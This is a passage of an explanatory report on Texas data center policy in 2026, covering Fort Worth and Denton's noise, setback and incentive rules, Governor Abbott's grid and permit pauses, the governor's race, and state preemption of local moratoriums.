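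Even a penalty of $2,000 a day comes to $730,000 a year, a small amount for the owner of a billion-dollar campus. Requiring the owner to pay to fix the problem would probably be a stronger deterrent, since quieter fans or new barriers could cost much more. That requirement would work only if the city could prove a violation. The commission's call for verification and enforcement standards addresses this weakness, but the city's summary doesn't specify the details.

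FOX 4's *Fort Worth considers data center zoning rules in response to residents' concerns* described the complaints compiled over five years as minimal. That is reassuring about the city's four existing data centers but offers little guidance on larger ones closer to homes. Residents also had less reason to complain to the city because it exempts industrial districts from its sound limits.

The commission's proposed pilot study would measure low-frequency noise at existing data centers, and a broader monitoring program would follow "as resources allow." The study would be most useful if it recorded C-weighted or octave-band levels, took readings at night and continued into summer, when cooling equipment runs hardest. The council would get summer readings late, because a moratorium adopted in February would end in May, or in August if extended.

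The commission recommended less on heat and air pollution, and nothing that would bind individual developers as a distance rule would. It wanted the city to make information about backup generators easy to find, and to consider in its long-range plans the heat that large data centers release and the air pollution from clusters of generators.

### Residents' and developers' objections to the distances

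Residents have mainly argued that the distances are too short. One told the zoning commission that data centers should be at least a mile from homes and that the city should treat them as heavy industry, according to *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* (Lopez, 2026). Alexander Montalvo, an activist who wants a moratorium, called the June proposals "half-measures" that did not address residents' concerns about noise, zoning, water or electricity. Helen Ratliff, a nurse from Arlington, was worried about children's health and said her daughter was considering leaving the Crowley area to get away from data centers.

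Other places have considered longer distances than Fort Worth. A draft ordinance in Linn Valley, Kansas, would require data centers to be at least 500 feet from homes, or 1,000 feet if they are large, according to the City of Linn Valley. It would also limit noise at the nearest home to 55 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night. By the same rule of thumb for a small source, increasing the distance from 350 to 1,000 feet would cut noise by about 9 decibels, which people would easily hear. Increasing it from 350 feet to a mile would cut noise by about 24 decibels, but a one-mile rule would probably leave few usable sites in a city of a million people.

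Developers have said less in public about the distances. Black Mountain accepted a distance of 300 feet for its site plan. Chernicoff listed the distance and noise proposals among those that developers nationwide might one day have to meet.

The strongest objection a developer could make is that a required distance from homes leaves less land for buildings. A square 100-acre site is about 2,087 feet on each side. With homes along one side, a 250-foot distance keeps buildings off 12 acres and a 350-foot distance keeps them off about 17. With homes on all four sides, those areas rise to 42 and 56 acres. The staff's draft would still have allowed parking and driveways in this strip.

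Requiring data centers to be 350 feet from homes would restrict small sites more than large ones. A square 10-acre site is 660 feet deep, so if it had homes on two opposite sides, there would be nowhere to build. A developer could reasonably ask to build closer if an independent study showed that the data center would be quiet enough. One zoning commissioner pointed out in July that noise varies with a data center's size, which is an argument against requiring the same distance for every data center.

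### What the cities earn from data centers

Fort Worth's data centers generated $83,018,299 in gross city property tax over the five years before McEachern's June presentation, an average of about $16.6 million a year. The total does not include what they paid to school districts, the county or other local governments.

According to McEachern's slides, data centers paid as much city property tax in fiscal 2025 as 8,378 homes of average value. Based on known projects in progress, city staff project that data centers will pay the equivalent of 22,718 such homes in fiscal 2031. The city's web page dates the same figures to 2024 and 2030, probably because taxes billed in late 2024, for example, fund fiscal 2025.

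If revenue in fiscal 2025 was close to the five-year average, the average home paid about $2,000, and the 2031 projection would be worth about $45 million a year at the same rate. Both amounts would be higher if revenue had been rising. The projection also depends on developers finishing their projects and filling them with equipment.

Net revenue is tax revenue minus the city's cost of serving the data centers and any tax it waives or returns as an incentive. The city describes the long-term effect of data centers on its services as minimal. That is plausible because data centers do not use libraries or parks, and 8,378 households would cost the city far more to serve. Data centers might therefore compare even better with houses on net revenue, except where the city has granted them large incentives.

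Server values also fall quickly. Texas cities tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, so a data center full of five-year-old computers may pay much less tax than when it opened. The staff's June proposal would have required companies receiving incentives to keep a minimum value of taxable equipment throughout the agreement. The commission likewise advised the city to consider a project's long-term risk and keep using enforceable performance terms.

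Denton has more kinds of data center revenue: property tax, sales tax, franchise fees that utilities pay to use city streets, and rent from companies that lease city land. A total of all four can't be compared directly with Fort Worth's $83 million, which is only property tax. Rent is probably the closest to net revenue, because a landlord of bare land has few expenses. DME keeps a much smaller share of its electricity sales, because it has to buy or generate the power it sells.

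### The but-for test

A city that offers a company a tax incentive has to ask whether the company would build there anyway, because if it would, the city is giving up tax revenue and getting nothing in return.

Suppose a data center would pay $10 million a year in city tax and its owner wants a 50% abatement for ten years. Over those ten years, the abatement brings the city $50 million if the owner would otherwise build elsewhere, but costs it $50 million if the owner would have built in the city anyway. On average, the city gains over that period only if there is a better than even chance that the owner would otherwise build elsewhere. Tax paid after the tenth year makes the deal more attractive, while the cost of city services makes it less so.

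The city cannot observe what a company would have done without a tax abatement, and the company benefits from saying it might go elsewhere. To get evidence, city staff proposed in June that applicants be required to show they were considering several viable sites. The proposal would also have required an identified end user and an initial investment of at least $500 million, and capped incentives at 50% of the tax revenue. A list of other sites is fairly weak evidence, because a company can keep looking at them after it has privately made its choice. McEachern's slides say data centers came to Texas because of cheap energy, fast permits, state incentives and land near power lines, none of which depends on a city tax abatement.

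Outside research gives the city more reason for doubt. Large data centers can be among a county's biggest taxpayers, but they often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Critics cited in the article worry that incentives may pay for investment that would have happened anyway. The Center for Business and Economic Research at Ball State University in Indiana found no real support for local incentives and a low probability that they would ever pay off, though it thought local governments should make the choice. Much of its case rests on the lack of new jobs, which matters less to a city that mainly wants the tax revenue.

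The commission recommended that Fort Worth continue its strict review of incentives and be more transparent about how it analyzes net revenue and whether a project would go ahead without the incentive. It also wanted the city to base decisions on direct, verifiable measures and to keep those measures separate from modeled effects on the wider economy, such as spending by construction workers. The city classifies all four economic recommendations as continuing what it already does. For residents, the main change would be the ability to check the city's reasoning before the council votes.

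If Edged builds its data center without the tax abatement that the council postponed in the spring, this may show the city did not need to offer one.

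## How did Texas go from recruiting data centers to pausing them?

Texas spent a decade attracting data centers with a state sales tax exemption and few land-use rules. By summer 2026, opposition had spread through rural Republican districts, and Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for reelection, ordered state agencies to stop approving new grid connections. He later told them to stop approving environmental permits too. On November 3, he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin who had promised a stricter pause. Ten days later, his office allowed environmental permitting to resume.

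### The incentives

A company that builds a large data center in Texas can avoid state sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years. Abbott signed the exemption, House Bill 2712, in 2015 (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). To qualify, a data center needed at least 250,000 square feet, $500 million in investment over five years, 40 qualifying jobs and a contract for 20 MW of transmission capacity (Medeiros, 2026, *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*). The exemption also covers the electricity and gas the data center uses directly.

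The state sales tax rate is 6.25%. A company that spent the minimum $500 million entirely on taxable equipment would save about $31 million, or roughly $780,000 for each of the 40 required jobs. The saving grows over 20 years because operators replace servers every few years. It also grows with project size, while the minimum number of jobs stays the same.

Developers also faced few local rules. Nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas are in unincorporated areas, where county officials have little power to regulate development, according to The Texas Tribune's *State Government*.

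By August 2026, The Texas Tribune had identified at least 335 operating data centers in the state and 248 planned ones. Only Virginia had a larger market, and Texas was on course to overtake it. These counts are rough because no government agency keeps a list. In March, Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* had put the number already in Texas at 605.

Abbott welcomed the growth. In November 2025 he joined Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment in the state and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development," according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

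### Senate Bill 6

The state had already begun to tighten its rules for connecting data centers to the grid. Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that want 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Those that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their power use when ERCOT orders it in an emergency.

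The law left much of the detail to the PUC. By July 2026 the PUC and ERCOT had rules to stop large data centers from diverting existing power away from the grid and a new screening process for connections, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). They were still developing stronger standards for new connections.

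Senate Bill 6 doesn't cap the number of data centers or regulate their noise or distance from homes. It also doesn't cover smaller projects such as QumulusAI's 20 MW data center in Denton, which is far below the law's size threshold.

### Abbott changes course

Abbott's first step in 2026 came on June 10, when he directed the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). At a campaign stop in Bullard on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax exemption he had signed, Mesa reported.

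The state also knew very little about the industry. The PUC had notified 377 companies of a survey on their water and power use, and 28 responded. State Rep. Brad Buckley, a Republican from Salado, called that "pretty pathetic" at a June hearing, according to The Texas Tribune. On July 17 the PUC's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, asked the Legislature for more authority over data centers.

Other Republican leaders were turning against the power lines that data centers would use. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that on July 31, Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick and state Sen. Charles Schwertner urged the PUC to reject applications for $33 billion worth of extra-high-voltage lines, which could also serve oil and gas operations.

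### What the August 3 order stopped

Abbott (2026) wrote to Gleeson and ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, directing them to audit every data center advancing through ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward." He set no end date. The PUC and ERCOT had to deny a connection to any project that did not comply.

Each developer had to report:

- tax breaks and other public money, received or expected
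- electricity use, including any plans to generate power on the site
- water use, water sources and cooling technology
- measures to protect neighbors from noise, light and traffic, including the distance from homes
- the project's owners

Much of this list overlaps with what Fort Worth's staff had proposed to regulate in June, but the state was only collecting information about noise and distance. At a Texas House hearing on August 19, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over such community effects and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Abbott's letter also does not cite a law that lets a governor halt grid connections, and the pause took effect because the PUC and ERCOT carried it out.

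ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, the first group of large projects that it planned to study together. Webb reported that ERCOT had intended to tell developers that week whether they qualified and to allocate power to them by spring 2027. For those projects, the order mainly delayed a study, since none of them was about to receive its allocation.

The audit grew over the following weeks. ERCOT first expected to cover 250 to 300 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). By mid-September it planned to survey more than 400, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), and the final number was 465. Developers had a strong reason to answer, since ERCOT would drop a data center from Batch Zero if it did not respond or failed verification, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s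 Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

The order did not affect data centers that were already running, new ones that planned to generate all their own power, or those in places outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso.

### Why developers will not build 474 GW

Abbott based the order on the 474 GW of requests before ERCOT. Data centers accounted for 90% of those requests, or about 427 GW if that share refers to power rather than the number of requests.

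Requests to connect to the grid overstate future construction because a place in line is valuable and cheap to get. Companies apply at several sites, and land speculators who have no tenant or lender yet can also apply, since a site with a grid connection sells for more. The $100,000 fee in Senate Bill 6 is too small to deter a company planning a billion-dollar campus, so the requirements to control the site and disclose similar requests probably do more to reduce excess requests.

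According to Webb, ERCOT estimated that up to 200 GW of projects could qualify for Batch Zero, but that 65 GW of this was the most likely to be built by 2032. That is about 14% of the 474 GW headline figure, but more than two-thirds of the highest demand the grid has ever met, so Abbott's concern about the grid does not depend on all 474 GW being built.

### The pause on environmental permits

On September 21, Abbott ordered the TCEQ to stop issuing permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board finished their audits, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). The order covered air permits and the stormwater permits that builders need for construction sites.

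This closed much of the gap in the August order, because a data center's own gas plant needs an air permit. The gap was large because nearly half of the gas-fired capacity proposed in Texas would supply data centers directly, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL). ACOEL also found that tighter control of large customers had pushed developers toward off-grid power.

The TCEQ did not fully carry out the order. In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance identified 35 permitting actions that the agency had taken since Abbott's letter, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the agency maintained it was complying. But the agency's automated filing system had been clearing some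 construction permits, and the TCEQ then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications. Its reviews of air emissions appeared unchanged, according to *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (Larned, 2026).

Abbott's office notified the TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community effects, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. ERCOT had answers from 433 of the 465 projects (93%) but did not plan to report its findings until December 10 or discuss them with the PUC until December 17, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott had justified the pause in September by saying that the TCEQ needed to consider information from the audit in its permit decisions, but the agency resumed those decisions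 before ERCOT had published any analysis.

Mesa reported that one of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 MW that would serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase in the Rio Grande Valley.

Headlines about the end of the "pause" referred only to environmental permits. Abbott's August order tied new grid connections to a completed audit, which ERCOT had not delivered as of early December. The pause on new connections was therefore apparently still in force when Denton adopted its moratorium.

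### The governor's race

Gina Hinojosa called in July for a moratorium that would last until the Legislature passed new laws. In her campaign's statement, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), she described communities as "powerless against these global corporations." She wanted laws that would end subsidies, ban nondisclosure agreements, require union labor and make developers prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. Communities would also get a say in whether and how data centers came to them.

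When Abbott announced his audit, Hinojosa objected that his pause "could be for one day." Her campaign website predicted that he would lift it on November 4, the day after the election. For the pause on environmental permits, that prediction was off by nine days.

Like her opponent, Hinojosa was campaigning against a tax exemption she had once supported. As a state representative in 2017, she voted for House Bill 4038, which made it easier for data centers to meet the exemption's job requirement, according to Medeiros. In 2023 she voted to extend the exemption to campuses on separate parcels of land, but the bill passed only the House.

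It is hard to say how much the issue contributed to Abbott's defeat. A Fox News poll in late July, before either state pause, had him only one point ahead. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the question was about their vote for Congress. Hinojosa also campaigned on public schools and the cost of living (Quasim, 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*).

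### Did opposition cross party lines?

Much of the conflict over data centers in Texas was in Republican territory. In May, at least 82 data centers, nearly 60% of those planned or under construction, were in state House districts that had voted for both Donald Trump and a Republican representative, according to Banner Press' *Texas Republicans have a data center problem* (2026).

A University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters, taken from August 5 to 13, found that 57% would oppose a data center in their community, 41% of them strongly. Bickerton reported that 30% would support one. Texas had not elected a Democratic governor in more than 35 years, so a majority that large almost certainly included many Republicans.

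The Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, was among Abbott's harshest critics. He called the August directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special session to pass laws. *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026), published by Gina Hinojosa's campaign, quotes some Republican opponents of data centers who told the Associated Press that they might not vote for Abbott. A campaign chooses quotations that help its candidate, but these are consistent with the poll.

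Denton's Nick Stevens, who described the matter as "not a red or blue issue," put support for a moratorium at nearly 70%. He may have confused support for a moratorium with opposition to a nearby data center, since his figure is close to a March Gallup result in which seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their own area. The Republican Party was divided, since Trump had criticized New York's Democratic governor for pausing construction of the largest data centers.

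### Warnings about lost investment

Energy analysts at BNEF warned that Abbott's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is to be built in Texas, according to a CNN report that Bickerton cited.

Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told Medeiros that statewide bans could endanger trillions of dollars in investment and tens of trillions in later economic growth. He was much less worried about local decisions. "Some communities will say ‘yes,’ and some communities will say ‘no,’" he said, adding that this was probably good. His objection therefore applies more to Hinojosa's plan than to Denton's or Fort Worth's.

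The industry was fairly conciliatory in August. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, hoped a quick audit would separate responsible developers from the rest. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) names Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara among the companies that committed to Abbott's standards. They had little to lose by supporting an audit, and they may have preferred it to the moratorium Hinojosa was proposing.

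After the election, Baird Equity Research named Oracle and CoreWeave as the companies with the most to lose. CoreWeave rents Core Scientific's converted halls in Denton. Mesa reported that analysts at TD Cowen thought Abbott's decision to resume permits would harden Democrats' demands and make an early deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely.

The trillion-dollar warnings are forecasts, and they apply more to a ban or a long moratorium than to a pause of a few months. After his pause, Abbott still announced a $16.8 billion SpaceX chip factory in Grimes County in August. A chip factory is a different kind of project, but the announcement is some evidence that a short pause on data centers did not drive away technology companies in general.

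### What Hinojosa can do in January

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the Legislature convenes. She can then rescind or replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the PUC and the TCEQ. She can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the Senate must confirm them, according to Mesa.

In July Hinojosa argued that a governor could impose a moratorium by emergency executive order, as quoted in Courier Texas' *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*. Abbott instead wrote letters to the agencies, and the TCEQ's response shows how much such a pause depends on an agency's cooperation. Hinojosa could also start with letters, but a developer might challenge a moratorium that had no audit or other review to justify it.

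She has said her moratorium would apply to "any new permits." Orders to state agencies could stop grid connections and environmental permits, but they would not stop a city from rezoning land or issuing a building permit. After winning, she tried to reassure businesses, telling CNN that she did not hate data centers but hated how they were "taking advantage of Texas."

Repealing the sales tax exemption may be the easiest part of her program. The bill has 23 supporters in the 31-member Senate, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs its finance committee. Repeal would not affect local tax abatements like the one Edged wants from Fort Worth. Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes from data centers, according to a November headline in The Gilmer Mirror.

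### Did the cities oppose the state or follow it?

| Date | State | Denton and Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | | Stevens raises the idea of a moratorium in Denton |
| June 10 | Abbott directs that data centers pay for their own grid infrastructure | |
| July 9 | | Five Fort Worth council members call for a moratorium |
| August 3 | Abbott pauses new grid connections | |
| August 4 and 11 | | Denton directs staff to proceed; Fort Worth starts the moratorium process |
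| September 21 | Abbott pauses environmental permits | |
| November 3 | Hinojosa defeats Abbott | |
| November 13 | Abbott's office clears the TCEQ to resume permits | |
| December 1 | | Denton adopts its moratorium |
| January 19, 2027 | Hinojosa takes office | |
| February 23 | | Fort Worth's tentative adoption vote |

Stevens and the Fort Worth council members had proposed moratoriums before Abbott ordered any pause, so the cities did not get the idea from him. San Marcos had already become the first Texas city to issue one in June, according to the Tribune. City councils and the governor were responding to the same public anger, which the councils heard first.

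The votes conflicted with the state's older policy. House Bill 2559 had made moratoriums harder to adopt only a year earlier, and the sales tax exemption was still in force. By August, though, voting to begin a moratorium no longer meant defying a governor who wanted more data centers. Abbott's order may have made that vote easier in Fort Worth, but it had the opposite effect on three Denton council members, who cited the audit as a reason not to pursue a city moratorium.

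Fort Worth's August 11 application rule required proof of a grid approval that the state had just stopped giving. Developers who needed a new approval could still ask the city to rezone land, but they could not meet the rule's condition for a building permit. The rule and the state pause therefore held back some projects in Fort Worth months before the city's own moratorium could.

Denton voted in December, after the TCEQ had resumed permits, so its vote went against the outgoing governor's latest decision but matched the incoming governor's promise. The argument the three opponents made in August was also somewhat weaker by then, because Abbott's office had shown how quickly it could end a state pause.

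State laws will probably take effect too late to replace the city moratoriums. Most bills that pass in 2027 will take effect on September 1, while Denton's moratorium must end by May 30 and Fort Worth's, if the council adopts and extends it, by August 22. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it. Otherwise, a pause by Hinojosa could cover state approvals until September 1, but the cities would have to rely on their own zoning, noise and water rules.

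## Can the state or a developer overturn a city's limits?

The Texas Legislature can override almost any city ordinance by passing a law, and a developer can ask a court to void an ordinance that conflicts with existing law. A permanent ban on data centers would be easier to overturn than a 90-day moratorium, because state law expressly allows the moratorium and it would probably expire before a court or the Legislature could act. Texas courts have given little guidance on data center moratoriums so far, since the best-known lawsuit over one ended in a settlement.

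### House Bill 2127

Preemption is the state's power to void local rules. Texas cities with more than 5,000 residents can adopt a charter and become home-rule cities, which can do anything that state law does not prohibit. Texas has 352 home-rule cities (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*), including Fort Worth and Denton. Courts have traditionally held that a state law overrides a home-rule city's rules only if the Legislature made that intention unmistakably clear.

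House Bill 2127, a 2023 law that opponents nicknamed the "Death Star" bill, greatly broadened preemption. It bars cities and counties from regulating in any field that eight state codes occupy, unless another statute expressly authorizes the local rule. The codes cover subjects such as labor, insurance, property and natural resources. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the law prevents Dallas and Austin, for example, from requiring water breaks for construction workers. Anyone injured by a local rule can sue to void it after giving the city three months' notice.

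Houston, San Antonio and El Paso challenged the law in 2023, and a Travis County judge declared it unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed that decision in July 2025, ruling that the cities had no standing to sue the state. On November 20, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the cities' appeal (Fechter, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court won’t hear challenge to “Death Star” law*).

Focal News' *Texas Supreme Court Won't Revive Cities' Challenge to 'Death Star' Law* (2026) describes the decision as cementing preemption, but also notes that the ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. If a developer sued a city, the city could presumably still raise that question in its defense. A separate lawsuit may show how far the law reaches. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, filed it in October 2025 for three Dallas taxpayers who object to 133 city ordinances.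 A Denton County judge dismissed the claims in April 2026, and an appeal is pending.

House Bill 2127 probably does not apply to ordinary zoning. Other statutes expressly authorize cities to zone and to adopt moratoriums, and its eight codes do not include the Water Code or the Utilities Code, which cover many of the concerns about data centers. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was less sure. He told Ma that the law had "theoretically pulled back home rule authority" and that it made cities cautious about protecting public health and safety.

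### Denton's fracking ban

Denton has already lost one dispute of this kind. In November 2014, about 59% of its voters approved a ban on fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping high-pressure fluid into rock. An oil and gas trade association and the state's General Land Office sued the next day.

The Legislature acted before the courts did, passing House Bill 40, which Abbott signed in May 2015. The law gave the state exclusive authority over oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate noise, lights, traffic and distance from homes, but only in ways that were "commercially reasonable." Denton's council repealed the ban in June. A similar law for data centers could let Fort Worth keep its noise and distance rules but bar any city from refusing data centers altogether.

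The Legislature is less likely to override a temporary pause. Denton's moratorium delays applications for 90 days under a procedure the Legislature wrote, while the fracking ban would have closed the city to an industry permanently. House Bill 40 also became law 195 days after Denton voted for the fracking ban. At that pace, a law overriding the December 1 moratorium would come in mid-June 2027, two weeks after the latest date the moratorium can end.

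### San Marcos's permanent ban

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, banned data centers on June 16, 2026. Its council voted 4-3 to define them in the city's land development code and exclude them from every zoning district. The ban has no end date, though some news accounts have called it a moratorium.

The council had rejected the ban in March, but Lorenzo Gonzalez, who had voted against it, later moved to reconsider. KSAT reported that he had hoped data centers would help the city's many low-income families but found that residents cared more about their neighborhoods and health than about "speculative" revenue.

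State Sen. Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who led the Senate's local government committee, told Ma that he planned to challenge the ban under House Bill 2127 and House Bill 2559, the 2025 moratorium law he sponsored in the Senate. He argued that a ban is in effect a moratorium that exceeds the 180-day limit. Land use experts replied that the moratorium law does not apply because San Marcos changed its zoning.

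The experts have the better reading of the text, but it oddly makes a short moratorium harder to pass than an indefinite ban. A city needs three-fourths of its council and at least 88 days of procedure to stop applications for three months, yet San Marcos banned data centers indefinitely with four votes out of seven. Legislators who dislike such bans have an obvious gap in the law to close.

Paterson thought courts could uphold the ban if it fit the city's comprehensive plan, its long-range land use policy. Bettencourt said no court had ever upheld a ban on any type of development. The ban was still in place when Ma wrote in July, and it is unclear whether Bettencourt has since followed through. No developer had a project pending inside the city, so it may be hard to find a plaintiff the ban has injured.

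Other cities have tried to get a similar result with less legal risk. Lockhart restricted data centers to heavy industrial land, which exists in only two parts of the city, and also planned to require special permits. Kerrville tightened its zoning and required approval of each project's water use. But Corpus Christi is pursuing a full ban, according to CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Moratoriums Spread as Backlash Grows*. Austin's council is considering one for large data centers.

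### Hill County's one-year pause

On May 12, commissioners in Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, voted 3-2 to pause data center construction in unincorporated areas for a year, citing public health and safety. The Texas Tribune reported that the county attorney, David Holmes, had warned them they could be sued. Paterson thought the county was on good legal ground because its pause had an end date and a purpose, though he said Texas had no good test case.

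A developer, RCM Hill, soon sued the county in federal court for $100 million. It mainly claimed that the county had no authority to impose a moratorium, according to *Machines Fight Back* (2026), an article by K&L Gates, a law firm that advises project investors. It also claimed that the moratorium had taken its property without compensation, denied it due process and interfered with its contracts.

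FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reports that RCM Hill said it had spent nearly $1 million on more than 800 acres. Most of the $100 million was therefore presumably for the value of the project it hoped to build. The company also said the pause would keep it out of Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large projects, and that potential tenants were considering backing out.

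The commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium on June 4, after 23 days, and adopted a checklist for developers instead, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. RCM Hill then withdrew its lawsuit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV. The court never ruled on any of the claims.

The payment was a thousandth of what RCM Hill had demanded, but according to MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, the lawsuit led several other counties to abandon similar plans. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners court, saw some benefit in the case because it revealed data center projects that the county had not known about.

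### Why counties are in a weaker position

A home-rule city can act unless state law forbids it, but a Texas county needs authority from the constitution or a statute. Counties generally cannot zone, so they typically cannot block a development, according to *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026). K&L Gates considered lack of authority perhaps developers' strongest argument against Texas counties.

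Bettencourt and Jared Patterson, who wrote House Bill 2559, made the same argument in February, when Hood County was considering a moratorium. They wrote that their 2025 law would have covered counties too if counties could adopt moratoriums, Texas Scorecard reported. State Rep. Shelby Slawson agreed that counties generally lack that power but replied that a 1999 law had given Hood County special regulatory authority, according to Texas Scorecard.

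Hood County's commissioners rejected the moratorium after Bettencourt asked Attorney General Ken Paxton for an opinion. Love (2026), in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*, reported that Paxton had not issued one by August 11 and that industry executives and political committees had given his U.S. Senate campaign at least $448,000. This does not show that the money affected the opinion. Delta County has asked the attorney general seven broader questions about moratoriums on data centers and energy projects, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*.

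An opinion the office issued in 2023 suggests how it might answer. The office found that counties had no specific authority to ban solar farms and probably could not use their powers over roads and public health to do so, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). Such opinions are advisory, so a court could disagree.

Counties may do better by using their existing review powers. In July, a judge dismissed developers' lawsuit seeking automatic approval of two data centers in Hood County, and the county could continue reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

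### Harlingen's 120-day pause

Harlingen, in the Rio Grande Valley, is a closer comparison for Denton and Fort Worth because it is a city. Cooke reports in *Harlingen city officials approve 120-day data center moratorium to modernize land regulations* that its council approved the moratorium with one dissenting vote. The city argued in a memo that the proposed projects would require more public infrastructure than it could responsibly plan for. The council also wanted time to update its land use rules.

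These reasons resemble two of the grounds in the state moratorium law, but that law allows only 90 days without an extension, so a developer could argue that the last 30 days of the pause were invalid. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the pause or what rules followed it.

The pause may also have missed the largest project nearby. The British developer Eneus Energy plans an 1,800-acre data center just outside Harlingen's limits.

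### What a developer could argue against Denton or Fort Worth

RCM Hill's main claim would be weak against either city, because the moratorium statute gives cities authority that counties lack. A claim for compensation would also be hard to win. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that moratoriums at Lake Tahoe totaling 32 months were not automatically takings of property. A developer would have to show that a much shorter pause had caused serious economic harm and upset reasonable investment plans. Losing a place in a grid study might be the best evidence of that harm.

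A developer could challenge Denton's findings by arguing that its shortage of transmission capacity does not qualify as a shortage of essential public facilities. The city could answer that it also needed new rules, but only if its written findings include that reason. Fort Worth has not adopted findings yet, so it can still write them to address this objection.

**Vested rights.** State law protects a project once the developer files an application that gives the city fair notice of it, and neither city's moratorium can stop a project that has vested this way. A dispute is more likely over what an earlier application covered. For example, a developer who had filed plans for an industrial park might claim that they included a data center. The city would probably reply that it had no notice of one, though neither city has publicly taken that position.

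**Exclusion of a lawful use.** Bettencourt argued against San Marcos that a city should not use zoning to ban anything everywhere. Fort Worth could answer that its moratorium is temporary and that data centers will remain legal in its industrial districts afterward. The permanent rules could be more vulnerable if the required distances were so long, or the council refused so many permits, that no one could build. The Fort Worth commission's 350-foot distance is unlikely to prevent building on large sites, and MultiState reports that El Paso requires 300 feet.

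Denton's moratorium is more open to challenge than Fort Worth's outside the city limits because it also covers Denton's utility service areas. A utility with a state certificate generally must serve customers in its territory, so a developer there could demand water or power. Denton has not said how it would respond, but it could argue that a short delay is not a refusal and that it lacks the capacity to serve a large new customer.

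Landowners can also remove their property from a city's extraterritorial jurisdiction under a 2023 law, Senate Bill 2038, according to the Compute Law Blog. Doing so could free the two data centers proposed in Fort Worth's extraterritorial jurisdiction from the city's rules on dividing land. It would help developers less around Denton, because leaving the jurisdiction does not by itself remove land from a utility's service area.

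A developer would have little time to make any of these arguments. Even a developer who gave Denton notice of a House Bill 2127 claim on December 1 could not sue under that law until about March 1, the day the moratorium expires. Other claims could go to court sooner, but a judge would have to act unusually fast to rule before the moratorium ends. A lawsuit would be more worthwhile if Denton extended the moratorium or if the developer wanted money for the delay.

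### Proposals for the 2027 Legislature

Democrats will control the Texas House and Republicans will keep the Senate when the session opens on January 12, according to Cobler (2026) in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*. Democrats have not controlled the House in decades. They also won the races for lieutenant governor and attorney general, according to Evans (2026) in *Texas election results*.

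Democratic lawmakers plan to push for repeal of House Bill 2127, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa supports them, but the Senate will probably resist, according to Cedar News' *Texas Supreme Court leaves Death Star law intact* (2026). Before the election, some House Republicans had suggested strengthening the law by letting the attorney general sue cities and seek financial penalties, according to Fechter's *Some Texas lawmakers want to beef up the 'Death Star' law* (2026). They may be less interested now that the power would go to a Democrat.

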